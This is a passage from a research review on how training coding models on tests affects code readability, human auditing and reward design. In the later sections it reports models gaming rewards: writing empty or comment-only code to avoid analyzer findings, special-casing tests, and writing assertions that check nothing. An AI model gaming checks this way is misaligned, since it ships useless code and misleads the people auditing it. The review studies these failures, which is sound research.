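This is evidence against a large loss of readability, but only for the assistants of late 2024. People worked alongside those assistants and could rewrite anything they found confusing, while current agents often write whole changes themselves. Adding a feature also differs from auditing, because a developer can extend a program successfully without noticing that it mishandles an unusual input.

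Human-written and generated code can also be hard to read in different ways. Ye and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of Python functions, each with one human-written and one generated solution to the same task. For the generated solution, they chose the answer with the highest readability score from five models, so the comparison reflects the models' best results. Two annotators then recorded what was wrong with the lower-scoring function in each pair.

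In human code, the annotators most often noted missing comments (60 times, compared with 10 in generated code) and inconsistent style (58 and 15). In generated code, the most common problems were excessive complexity (48 times, compared with 41 in human code) and redundant comments (24 and 3). The annotators noted both problems more often in generated code even though it was the lower-scoring function in only 267 of the pairs. They also noted unnecessary variables and unexplained calls to outside libraries in generated code.

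Ye and colleagues did not ask anyone to find faults, so their study cannot show which of these problems matter most in an audit. Inconsistent style may be only a nuisance, but an auditor has to check every unnecessary branch. Balepur and colleagues found that, among the 27 students who used the agent, those with shorter programs and a smaller share of comment lines understood their code better. The result was exploratory, and the students who understood more may just have asked the agent for simpler programs.

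### Checking a specification instead of the program

Auditors could avoid reading long programs by reading a short specification of what each program should do and having a computer check the program against it. The most thorough version of this is formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. But the proof does not show that the specification describes what people want, so somebody still has to read the specification and judge that.

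The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that model-written code is hard to check, because programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. The assertions were one-line checks that older OpenAI models had written for 26 short Python functions. Each of the 86 participants judged ten assertions while seeing the function and its description, and could assume that the function was correct. They had so little to read that the amount of code cannot explain their mistakes. But the study included no human-written assertions, so it does not show that model-written ones are harder to check.

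One function should return the values that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. This is the incorrect assertion for it, with shorter variable names:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`. The assertion goes through `a` and counts the value 1 twice, so it compares the output with `[1, 1]` and fails when the code is right. Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong.

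It would do even more harm as a specification. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it for every input, because no value appears exactly once in an empty list. A verifier would reject the correct function and approve that useless one.

The correct assertion for the same function requires every value in the result to appear in both lists, and the result to be in order without repeats. About 92% of participants recognised it as correct, which Kaufman and colleagues defined as never rejecting a right answer. Yet the function that always returns an empty list also satisfies this assertion, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared values. An auditor therefore has to check a specification for omissions as well as errors. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation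 of only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch.

Some assertions came with a comment describing them, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even accurate ones made no significant difference. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly when the comment left out part of what the assertion required, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones (p = 0.037). Incomplete comments also raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

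Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. In a follow-up, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud as they judged five assertions each. They did better when they could match each part of an assertion to part of the function's description. Specifications that allow this matching might be easier to audit, but the follow-up was too small to establish this.

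### Code labelled as AI-written

No published experiment appears to compare how many faults reviewers find in human-written and model-written changes when the faults are equally hard to find. The METR study described earlier hid who had written each change, but it recorded whether maintainers would accept the change, not whether they caught known faults. Other researchers have varied only what reviewers believe about who wrote the code. Their experiments can show whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it, but not whether AI-written code is harder to check.

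In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by an AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes moved between fixations, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

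In an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written a change. This would be risky if the model had been trained on similar tests.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each came with a note giving the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The stated seniority biased the reviews, but the stated AI use did not. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a larger experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect changes labelled as human or AI work. Its data can show whether the label changes how well developers distinguish correct changes from incorrect ones (d′) or only how readily they accept changes.

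### Too much code for the time

These experiments gave each person only a few short pieces of code, so they don't test how the volume of code affects checking. The figures from Oertel and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their participants spent about four minutes on an unseen method and found 67% of its faults, so an auditor working at that pace could check about 14 methods in an hour. If an agent's change contained 56 such methods and the auditor approved the rest unread after an hour, the auditor would find only about 17% of the faults, even though the code was no less legible.

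Clearer code would still help. If the auditor could check each method in half the time with the same accuracy, the share of faults found would double to about a third. A real auditor might instead read everything quickly or concentrate on the riskiest parts. Researchers could measure how much hurrying reduces accuracy by giving people two, four or eight minutes to check similar programs.

### Why these studies do not isolate training on tests

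Wen and colleagues compared one model before and after training on test results, but none of these studies did. A model's code may differ from human code because of the text the model first learned from, the answers it imitated, or its training on human preferences or tests. Even if Borg and colleagues had found that AI-assisted code was much harder to extend, they could not have said which of these was the cause.

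## How readable current models' code is, and whether that helps the models

The newest models write cleaner code than older ones on automatic measures, but agents' code still tends to become more tangled as they add to it. These comparisons do not show how training on tests affects readability, because the models differ in many other ways. So far, simplifying code's structure has not measurably helped models extend it correctly.

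### How SlopCodeBench works

Most coding benchmarks give a model one task and never use its program again. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Each of its 36 problems is divided into three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for 196 in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do from a user's point of view, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests.

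One problem is to build a code search tool that at first only has to find text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

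complexity mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. The largest has 49 lines and a complexity of 16, so its mass is 16 × 7 = 112. The other two each have 16 lines, with complexities of 5 and 2, so their masses are 20 and 8. The erosion score is 112 ÷ 140, or 0.80.

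Suppose the agent moves seven of the large function's 15 decision points into a helper function. The two resulting functions have complexities of 9 and 8, so erosion falls to zero, although the program still makes the same decisions. The split may help a reader if the helper does one clear job, but the score is zero either way. Erosion also doesn't detect dense code in small functions. All the leap-year functions described earlier score zero, including the faulty ones.

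The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged, duplicated or both. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 ÷ 200, or 0.35.

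### What happened as agents extended their programs

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so an early mistake can count against an agent several times.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function increased from 27.5 to 69. Some of this growth is natural as a program gains features, but the rise in erosion means that complexity also became more concentrated.

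One program by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Opus had replaced the library with its own code, which handled seven options separately. Each option had one branch for a value after a space and another for a value after an equals sign. A single helper function could have handled all seven, leaving an auditor one piece of logic to check instead of 14 branches.

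Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the human projects averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Human projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, had about the same erosion as those with more than 10,000. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects.

These differences are large, but people and agents were not doing the same work. The agents built new tools in a few big steps, and their instructions were only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their code needed. The human projects were often mature, so a change may be a small fix rather than a new feature. A fairer comparison would have programmers complete the same checkpoints without knowing what the later ones require.

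### Differences between models

The scores of two companies' models moved in opposite directions over successive releases:

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
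| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The scores also depend on the software that runs the agent. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, lists the open model GLM 5.1 with an erosion of 0.68 in Claude Code and 0.55 in OpenCode, which is about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. The leaderboard also lists GPT-5.5 with a verbosity of 0.27 rather than 0.32, but the same erosion and cost, so the way wasteful lines are counted has probably changed.

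The leaderboard's newest entries are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen models that were current in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.33, Gemini 4 Argon 0.35 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.36. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 0.57. The best scores are close to the human projects' average of 0.34, but part of the improvement over earlier models may come from differences in set-up.

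Across the thirteen models, erosion correlated at −0.97 with success on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, so models that did better on it tended to write less eroded code. Kadam found a similar pattern in shorter programs. The number of maintainability issues a static analyzer reported per thousand lines correlated at −0.96 with success on recent programming contests. Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems and its code had 21 issues per thousand lines, while gpt-oss-120b solved 22% and its code had 29.

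Three of the thirteen models are far weaker than the rest, which can inflate a correlation. Without them, the correlations in Kadam's figures are still about −0.90 for erosion and −0.93 for maintainability issues. Among Orlanski and colleagues' fifteen older models, erosion correlated much more weakly with the share of checkpoints passed (about −0.47), and much of that correlation came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

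Another of Kadam's results is less favourable to the stronger models. FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to existing projects, gives one score for correctness and another that also takes code quality into account. Including quality lowered Opus 5.5's score from 59.2 to 53.1, a loss of about 10%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 7.0 to 5.9, a loss of about 15%. Stronger models wrote many more good solutions, but the percentage lost ranged from 8% to 15% across all thirteen models and had no clear relationship with ability.

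### What asking for cleaner code changed

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list of patterns had the larger effect:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
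| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompts made the code cleaner from the start but generally did not slow its later decline. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the checkpoints when it had the list. GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the list and 29 without it. The true drop in correctness may be smaller, because Orlanski and colleagues used each model's best run with the ordinary prompt for the comparison, which favours that prompt.

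A reminder during the work can have an even larger effect. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a standard message after each turn that changed code. The control version contained instructions about code quality feedback but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, this reminder alone lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion from about 0.43 to 0.05. The model could evidently write code with very few complex functions but did not do so by default.

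### Why these comparisons do not isolate training on tests

Models differ in size and in every stage of their training, including how much of it used tests. The leading companies do not publish the full mix of rewards they use. Some may already reward clean code, which would lower erosion regardless of how training on test results affected it.

A falling score could therefore hide harm from training on tests. In a hypothetical example, an older model's code has 26 maintainability issues per thousand lines. Better data and preference training would reduce that to 20 in its successor, but training on tests adds two, for a total of 22. Someone comparing the two releases would see four fewer issues and might conclude that training on tests was harmless. Someone could also blame training on tests for problems with other causes. Opus 4.7's high erosion, for example, could come from its other training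 or from the way Claude Code presents the task.

The solution is to compare the same model before and after training on tests, as Wen and colleagues did with a small model. A company could do this with a current model by running SlopCodeBench on the versions it saves during training. The results would still be automatic scores, which predict how well people understand the code moderately well at best.

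One result from Chapados and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure from tests, although it concerns instructions rather than training. Some agents received feedback only on which of their changed lines their own tests did not cover. On SlopCodeBench, three of the four models wrote more eroded code with this feedback than with the plain reminder, and the average increase in erosion across all four was about 0.06. Attention to testing can apparently make a program's structure worse when the feedback does not also address structure.

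### What maintainers objected to

The METR study described earlier has the advantage of using people's verdicts on model-written code. It adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which they accepted human-written changes. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average.

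The size of that gap is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests, because the 68% comes from only 47 human-written changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the example model's score between 42% and 62%.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. The poor-quality category included long-winded code and code that ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The maintainers could not run tests and knew the changes had passed some, so they must have found most of these errors by reading the code, which was at least legible enough for that. But nobody knows how many errors they missed, so the study cannot measure how often they wrongly approved code.

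Each rejection had only one main reason, so the quality category may also leave out code that was both wrong and hard to follow. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in quality than Anthropic's models. On SlopCodeBench, several later OpenAI models had less erosion than Anthropic's. The two studies used different models, so OpenAI's may have improved. Maintainers may also care about things that erosion does not measure, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions.

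If companies train models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, test scores should rise faster than acceptance rates. METR found that they did, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study gives little evidence either way about whether companies train models like this.

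METR does not regard the rejections as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after receiving comments, and METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, METR's staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Current agents often make changes of that size, and the verdicts on small changes may not apply to larger ones.

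### Whether simpler code helps the models

If tangled code made models' own work harder, companies would have a reason to simplify it even if no person ever read it. Chapados and colleagues tested this with four newer models, two open (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two closed (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). After each turn that changed code, some agents received a list of the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. Others received this list and the report on untested lines. The control group received only the reminder.

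The lists almost eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench. GPT-6 Luna's erosion fell from 0.70 with the reminder to less than 0.01 with the lists, and GLM's fell from 0.53 to about zero. Erosion also fell for all four models on Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications. The effect was smaller on SWE-EVO, where agents update a published project to its next release and did not write most of the code.

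This simpler structure did not clearly make the programs more correct. The table shows how the combined feedback changed scores on hidden tests, averaged over the four models:

| Benchmark | Change in score, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | +3.1 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| SlopCodeBench | −1.7 | −3.6 to +0.1 |
| SWE-EVO | +2.7 | −0.2 to +5.6 |

SlopCodeBench is the most relevant of the three because its agents have to build on their own earlier code. It is also the only one where the average score fell. If unfinished runs count as zero, the score fell by 4.0 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback may therefore have made the code slightly less correct.

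The lack of benefit may be partly because much of the code became simpler only as measured by the erosion score. Chapados and colleagues moved the contents of helper functions that a program used only once back to where the program called them. After that, only 8% to 18% of the reduction in erosion on SlopCodeBench remained for the three models other than Haiku. Most of the reduction had come from splitting functions, as in the three-function example above. Some of the simplification was real, however, because total branching in these three models' programs fell by 14% to 21%.

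Chapados and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The programs may have been too small for their structure to matter much, and the benefit may appear only in codebases of millions of lines. Many of the failures also had causes that simpler code cannot fix, such as misread specifications and missed edge cases in functions that were already simple.

Orlanski and colleagues' data are consistent with structure having little effect on correctness at this scale. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with the cost of that checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. This may be because harder problems have longer programs, but reading more code does take more tokens, however well organised it is.

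### Names and layout

Names, unlike structure, can indicate what a piece of code is for. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved more incorrect programs when variables had random names. That model is old and was judging code rather than editing it, but the result shows that a model can depend on some of the same clues as a person.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) uses measures of code health to quantify how well code suits AI tools. It includes a summary that Claude Code wrote after reorganising some Python files. The summary lists descriptive names instead of cryptic ones, named constants instead of unexplained numbers, and less nesting. A human reviewer would probably ask for the same changes. But the summary only describes what Claude changed, so it is not evidence that a model could edit the new files more reliably.

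Models' and people's needs could most easily differ on layout. In many languages, most spaces and line breaks have no effect on what the program does, but they use tokens, which cost money. A developer could remove them (apart from Python's indentation) before a model reads the code and have an automatic formatter restore them for people. Auditors would lose nothing, because the formatter can rebuild the layout from the code alone. Shortening meaningful names to single letters would also save tokens, but it would do lasting harm to readability because the formatter can't recover the original names.

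### When repeated changes could reward clear code

When a model has to keep extending its own program and is rewarded for the later versions too, a test-only reward can favour clear code, depending on how soon the benefits outweigh the effort. Suppose keeping the code clear lowers the chance of passing the first round by 2 percentage points, because tidying up uses some of the agent's limited time, but raises the chance in each later round by 0.5 points. Over three rounds, clear code loses 1 point in total. Over eight, it gains 1.5 points, so the reward would slightly favour it.

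Such a small advantage would be hard for training to pick up. If the model had an even chance of passing each of the eight rounds, luck alone would typically move its total by about 1.4 rounds, nearly a hundred times the advantage of 0.015 rounds. A researcher would need about 140,000 attempts in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about as many in total as the roughly 270,000 programs produced in the Amazon team's whole coding stage. Random drift towards one style, as in the simulations described earlier, could easily outweigh the advantage.

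Chapados and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage on current benchmarks may be smaller still or not exist. Developers could increase it by using longer sequences of changes and larger programs. The later requests would also have to be hard to predict, because otherwise the model could prepare for those particular requests without making the program easier to change in general.

Rewriting must also be harder than extending, because a model that can easily start again has little reason to keep its old code clear. Snorkel AI observes that even minor modifications often lead to a rewrite of the entire code base, since that is easier than extending what an agent wrote. But in Orlanski and colleagues' runs, agents rewrote less as the programs grew. The lines they changed fell from 97% of the program's size early on to 30% near the end, so longer tasks may make rewriting harder than extending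 without any special design.

Subtracting the cost of the model's work from its reward would penalize untidy code sooner. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last. With that cost subtracted, a model could earn a higher reward by leaving itself less code to read. But program length predicted cost much better than erosion did, so the reward might mainly encourage short code, even when it is harder to read. The compressed leap-year function, for example, is shorter than the direct one.

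### Code that is clear only to a model

Such a reward would favour code that the model can work with, which may not suit a person. A model can keep thousands of lines in its context, while a person has to remember what an earlier function did or go back and look. Fourteen nearly identical branches may be tedious for a person to compare but easy for a model. A model may also recognise immediately that 16 times 25 is 400, and so lose nothing by writing the leap-year rule in compressed form.

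The same model, or a copy of it, writes the code and later extends it. If the model always stores dates in an unusual format or uses the name `k2` for a second index, its copies may guess the meaning correctly because they have the same habits. Training would then not reward the model for explaining those habits to other readers. Using a different model for the later rounds would discourage conventions that only one model understands, but the two models might still share many that are unfamiliar to people.

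Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9%. A reward based on this kind of test would favour libraries that other agents can use well, but their internal code could still be hard for people to check.

Code structure that helps people can also slow agents down. Splitting a program into many small, well-named files may help a person find the right part, but an agent has to take extra steps to open them. Chapados and colleagues point out that ideas about clean code come from people, and that nobody yet knows whether they suit "readers with context windows".

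An experiment could measure how far clarity to people and clarity to models overlap. Researchers would train one copy of a model on single tasks and another on long sequences of changes, rewarding both only for test results. They would then plant the same faults in programs from each copy and ask both people and models to find them within a time limit. If only the models found more faults in the second copy's programs, training on long sequences would have made code clearer to models without helping human auditors.

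## Adding readability to the reward

Developers can also reward readability directly. They can add a readability score to the test result, give credit for readability only to programs that pass, or use a preference model, which learns from people's choices between programs. In experiments, rewards that include a static analyzer's results have greatly reduced the problems the analyzer reports. It is still unclear whether these rewards help people understand the code or how much they reduce its correctness.

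### A weighted sum of tests and readability

The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum:

reward = test result + 0.3 × readability score

The reward is the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, plus 0.3 times a readability score between 0 and 1. A tidy program that fails the tests and scores 0.9 for readability gets a reward of 0.27, while an untidy program that passes and scores 0.2 gets 1.06. Every passing program gets a higher reward than every failing one, so adding the two scores seems safe.

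But the model has to write its code before the tests show whether the code passes. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard problem scores 0.5 for readability and passes 5% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. A short, nearly empty function that always fails but scores 0.9 for readability earns 0.27. With these numbers, the nearly empty function earns more on average whenever a serious attempt would pass less than 12% of the time.

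GRPO adds to the problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 programs in a group will fail in about 44% of rounds. Under a test-only reward, such a group produces no update. Under the sum, suppose four of the 16 programs are nearly empty and earn 0.27 each, while the other 12 are serious attempts and earn 0.15 each. The average reward is 0.18 and the standard deviation is about 0.052, so the nearly empty programs have an advantage of +1.73 and the serious attempts −0.58. These are the same advantages that four passing and twelve failing programs had under the test-only reward. Because the rewards in this group differ only in tidiness, the update trains the model to write short, empty code.

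A smaller weight does not change the advantages in these groups, because the differences between rewards shrink by the same factor as their standard deviation (tenfold for a weight of 0.03). Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, would push the model towards the empty programs only about an eighth as hard as towards passing ones.

### REAL, a reward from tests and an analyzer

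Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used a weighted sum in a system called REAL:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if a static analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise. A program that cannot run receives −1. Yao and colleagues describe averaging the two parts, so α is one half. A clean program that runs but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one reported problem.

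For maintainability, the analyzer was MyPy, which checks types. It reports, for example, a function that does not declare what kind of value it returns, or code that divides text by a number. Type checking covers a narrow part of readability. The direct leap-year function would fail because it declares no types. The compressed one would pass if its first line were `def is_leap(y: int) -> bool:`, even with the wrong number in it.

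Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on another 519. These are the results for the largest, with seven billion parameters:

| Reward | Passed all tests | No reported problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Analyzer only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and analyzer | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

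Adding the analyzer to the reward made most programs clean without a large drop in the pass rate. The three-billion-parameter model solved three fewer problems with the combined reward than with tests alone, and the smallest model solved 29 more. However, the same analyzer also produced the final measurement, and nobody read the programs to see whether they had become easier to check.

The table also shows that training on tests alone left the share of passing programs with no reported type problems at about 18%. The tests did not check for type problems, so this result matches what the ideal case described earlier predicts.

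The result was very different for security. When the same model trained on tests alone, its pass rate on 85 tasks that involved writing database queries rose from 65% to 87%, but the share of its passing programs with no detected vulnerability fell from 91% to 4%. Newly solved problems cannot explain the drop, because even if every new solution had been insecure, about two thirds of the passing programs would still have had no detected vulnerability. The model must have changed how it wrote solutions to problems it could already solve. With the combined reward, it passed 86% of the tasks and the analyzer found no vulnerability in any program. This shows that a test-only reward can badly damage a property it does not measure, though the evidence is about security rather than readability.

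### Rewarding readability only when the tests pass

A gate that rewards readability only when a program passes its tests removes the incentive to give up on solving the problem. A failing program earns 0, while a passing one earns 1 plus 0.3 times its readability score. If all 16 programs in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of correctness filter for code generation, citing Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program works.

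Even with the gate, the model can gain reward by trading some correctness for tidiness. A tidy passing program earns 1.27 and an untidy one 1.06, so writing tidily raises the average reward unless it lowers the pass rate by more than about a sixth. For example, tidy programs that pass 51% of the time earn more on average than untidy ones that pass 60% of the time. A smaller weight on readability would lower this threshold.

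With a gate, the model also learns most about readability from problems it always solves. Suppose a problem is harder and only four of 16 programs pass, three of them untidy and one tidy. The tidy program has an advantage of about 2.05 and each untidy one about 1.62. Together, the three untidy programs still have more influence on the update, so the bonus slows the drift towards the more common style but does not reverse it. If all 16 pass and four are tidy, the tidy programs have an advantage of +1.73 and the untidy ones −0.58. Chang and colleagues removed problems that the model always solves before training because it learns nothing about correctness from them, but a developer who uses a gate would have reason to keep them.

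Finally, a gate can only block incorrect code that fails its tests. The function that returns "true" only for 2000 and 2024 passes the four leap-year tests, and its single short line would probably earn a high readability score. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect special-casing of tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

Another option is to introduce the rewards in stages. Ouyang and colleagues first rewarded the correct output format, then valid syntax, then a clean report from a static checker, and finally passing tests. The model moved to the next stage once its recent scores passed a threshold. They compared this with adding all four rewards together from the start. For DiffuCoder, a model that revises many parts of a program at once instead of writing from left to right, using all four at once lowered the HumanEval score from 65.2% to 57.3%. With stages and the higher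 of two thresholds, the score was 64.6%. Staging also improved the HumanEval score of the other model they tested, from 87.2% to 90.2%. Ouyang and colleagues measured only pass rates, so the effect on readability is unknown.

### Preference models

A preference model gives each program a score based on which programs people have preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability that people prefer a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of b − score of a))

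If one program scores 2 points higher than another, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero, and different models may use different scales. This makes it harder to safely add a weighted readability score to the test reward. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. If readability scores run from −2 to 2 and have a weight of 0.3, the most readable failing program earns 0.6, more than the 0.4 earned by the least readable passing program.

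In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained preference models for code in eight programming languages. Many of the examples came from changes programmers made to GitHub projects. When a programmer changed a file to improve its style, for instance, Paul and colleagues treated the new version as preferred to the old one. They used language models to filter out changes with mixed or unclear purposes and to write a task description for each of the rest. The full data set has more than 350,000 pairs and covers readability, correctness, speed, memory use and security.

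The largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, chose the preferred version in 87.6% of about 1,500 pairs that tested readability and maintainability. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so in 78.8%, and the best existing model in the comparison did so in 75.5%. Each pair contains two versions of the same code, which is the kind of comparison GRPO needs. A version of Themis trained only on correctness preferences chose the more readable program 62% of the time, so the reward model needs training examples for readability too.

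However, the preferred version is only the one that a programmer and the project's maintainers kept, and nobody tested whether it was easier to understand. Paul and colleagues had the models rank programs but did not train a code model on their scores. A code model trained that way could find ways to raise its score that do not appear in the GitHub changes. On pairs of correct and incorrect programs that included tricks to mislead a judge, the largest Themis model chose correctly about 82% of the time, but the smallest did little better than chance.

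At least one AI company has trained a released model partly towards human preferences about code. According to *Introducing Codex* and a system card addendum (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make codex-1 write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". The same training taught the model to keep running tests until they passed. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*, OpenAI's Embiricos said the company had trained the model to infer a project's style from its code, "because code style matters as much as correctness".

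This description could fit a preference model, an LLM judge or a set of rules. It confirms that current models' code may reflect rewards for style as well as for passing tests. Rewarding code that matches reviewers' preferences could also raise the false approval rate. Training on tests that imitated people's limited checking raised that rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### How models game readability rewards

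Yao and colleagues report the clearest case of gaming. In early experiments with security tasks, they rewarded a model only for avoiding problems that their analyzer could detect. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Yao and colleagues introduced the combined reward to prevent this.

Models do not always collapse this way. In the table above, the model trained only on the analyzer's verdict still solved 56.5% of the problems, but the smallest model's pass rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4% with the same reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that rewarding only a clean static check generally improved the test scores of three of their four models. How far a model degrades therefore depends on the model, the task and what the checker accepts.

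A model can easily satisfy some readability rewards without doing anything useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write tests for C# methods. They rewarded visible features of good tests, such as calling the method and including an assertion, but not finding bugs. Training raised the number of tests with these features by up to about a fifth. But a test can have both features and still check nothing, for example if it calls the method and then asserts that 1 equals 1.

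Similar problems occur when models revise code without any further training. Kadam cites a study in which an effectively empty output received a perfect score on the Maintainability Index. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied the analyzer CodeQL. Preference rewards are biased towards length, so they could instead encourage long programs with many comments. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for this bias.

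### A controlled comparison

In October 2026, Kadam published an experiment comparing several ways of improving code on the same models and problems. In one part, he used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models (31 and 26 billion parameters) to write programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings.

Kadam compared the trained models with best-of-n selection from the original models. For each problem, the original model wrote four programs. A script removed those that failed the examples in the problem description and kept the one with the fewest findings, giving serious findings more weight. The trained models also had four attempts and the same selection rule, so the comparison shows what training added to selection:

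| Measure | 31B: one attempt | 31B: best of 4 | 31B: trained, best of 4 | 26B: one attempt | 26B: best of 4 | 26B: trained, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive Complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
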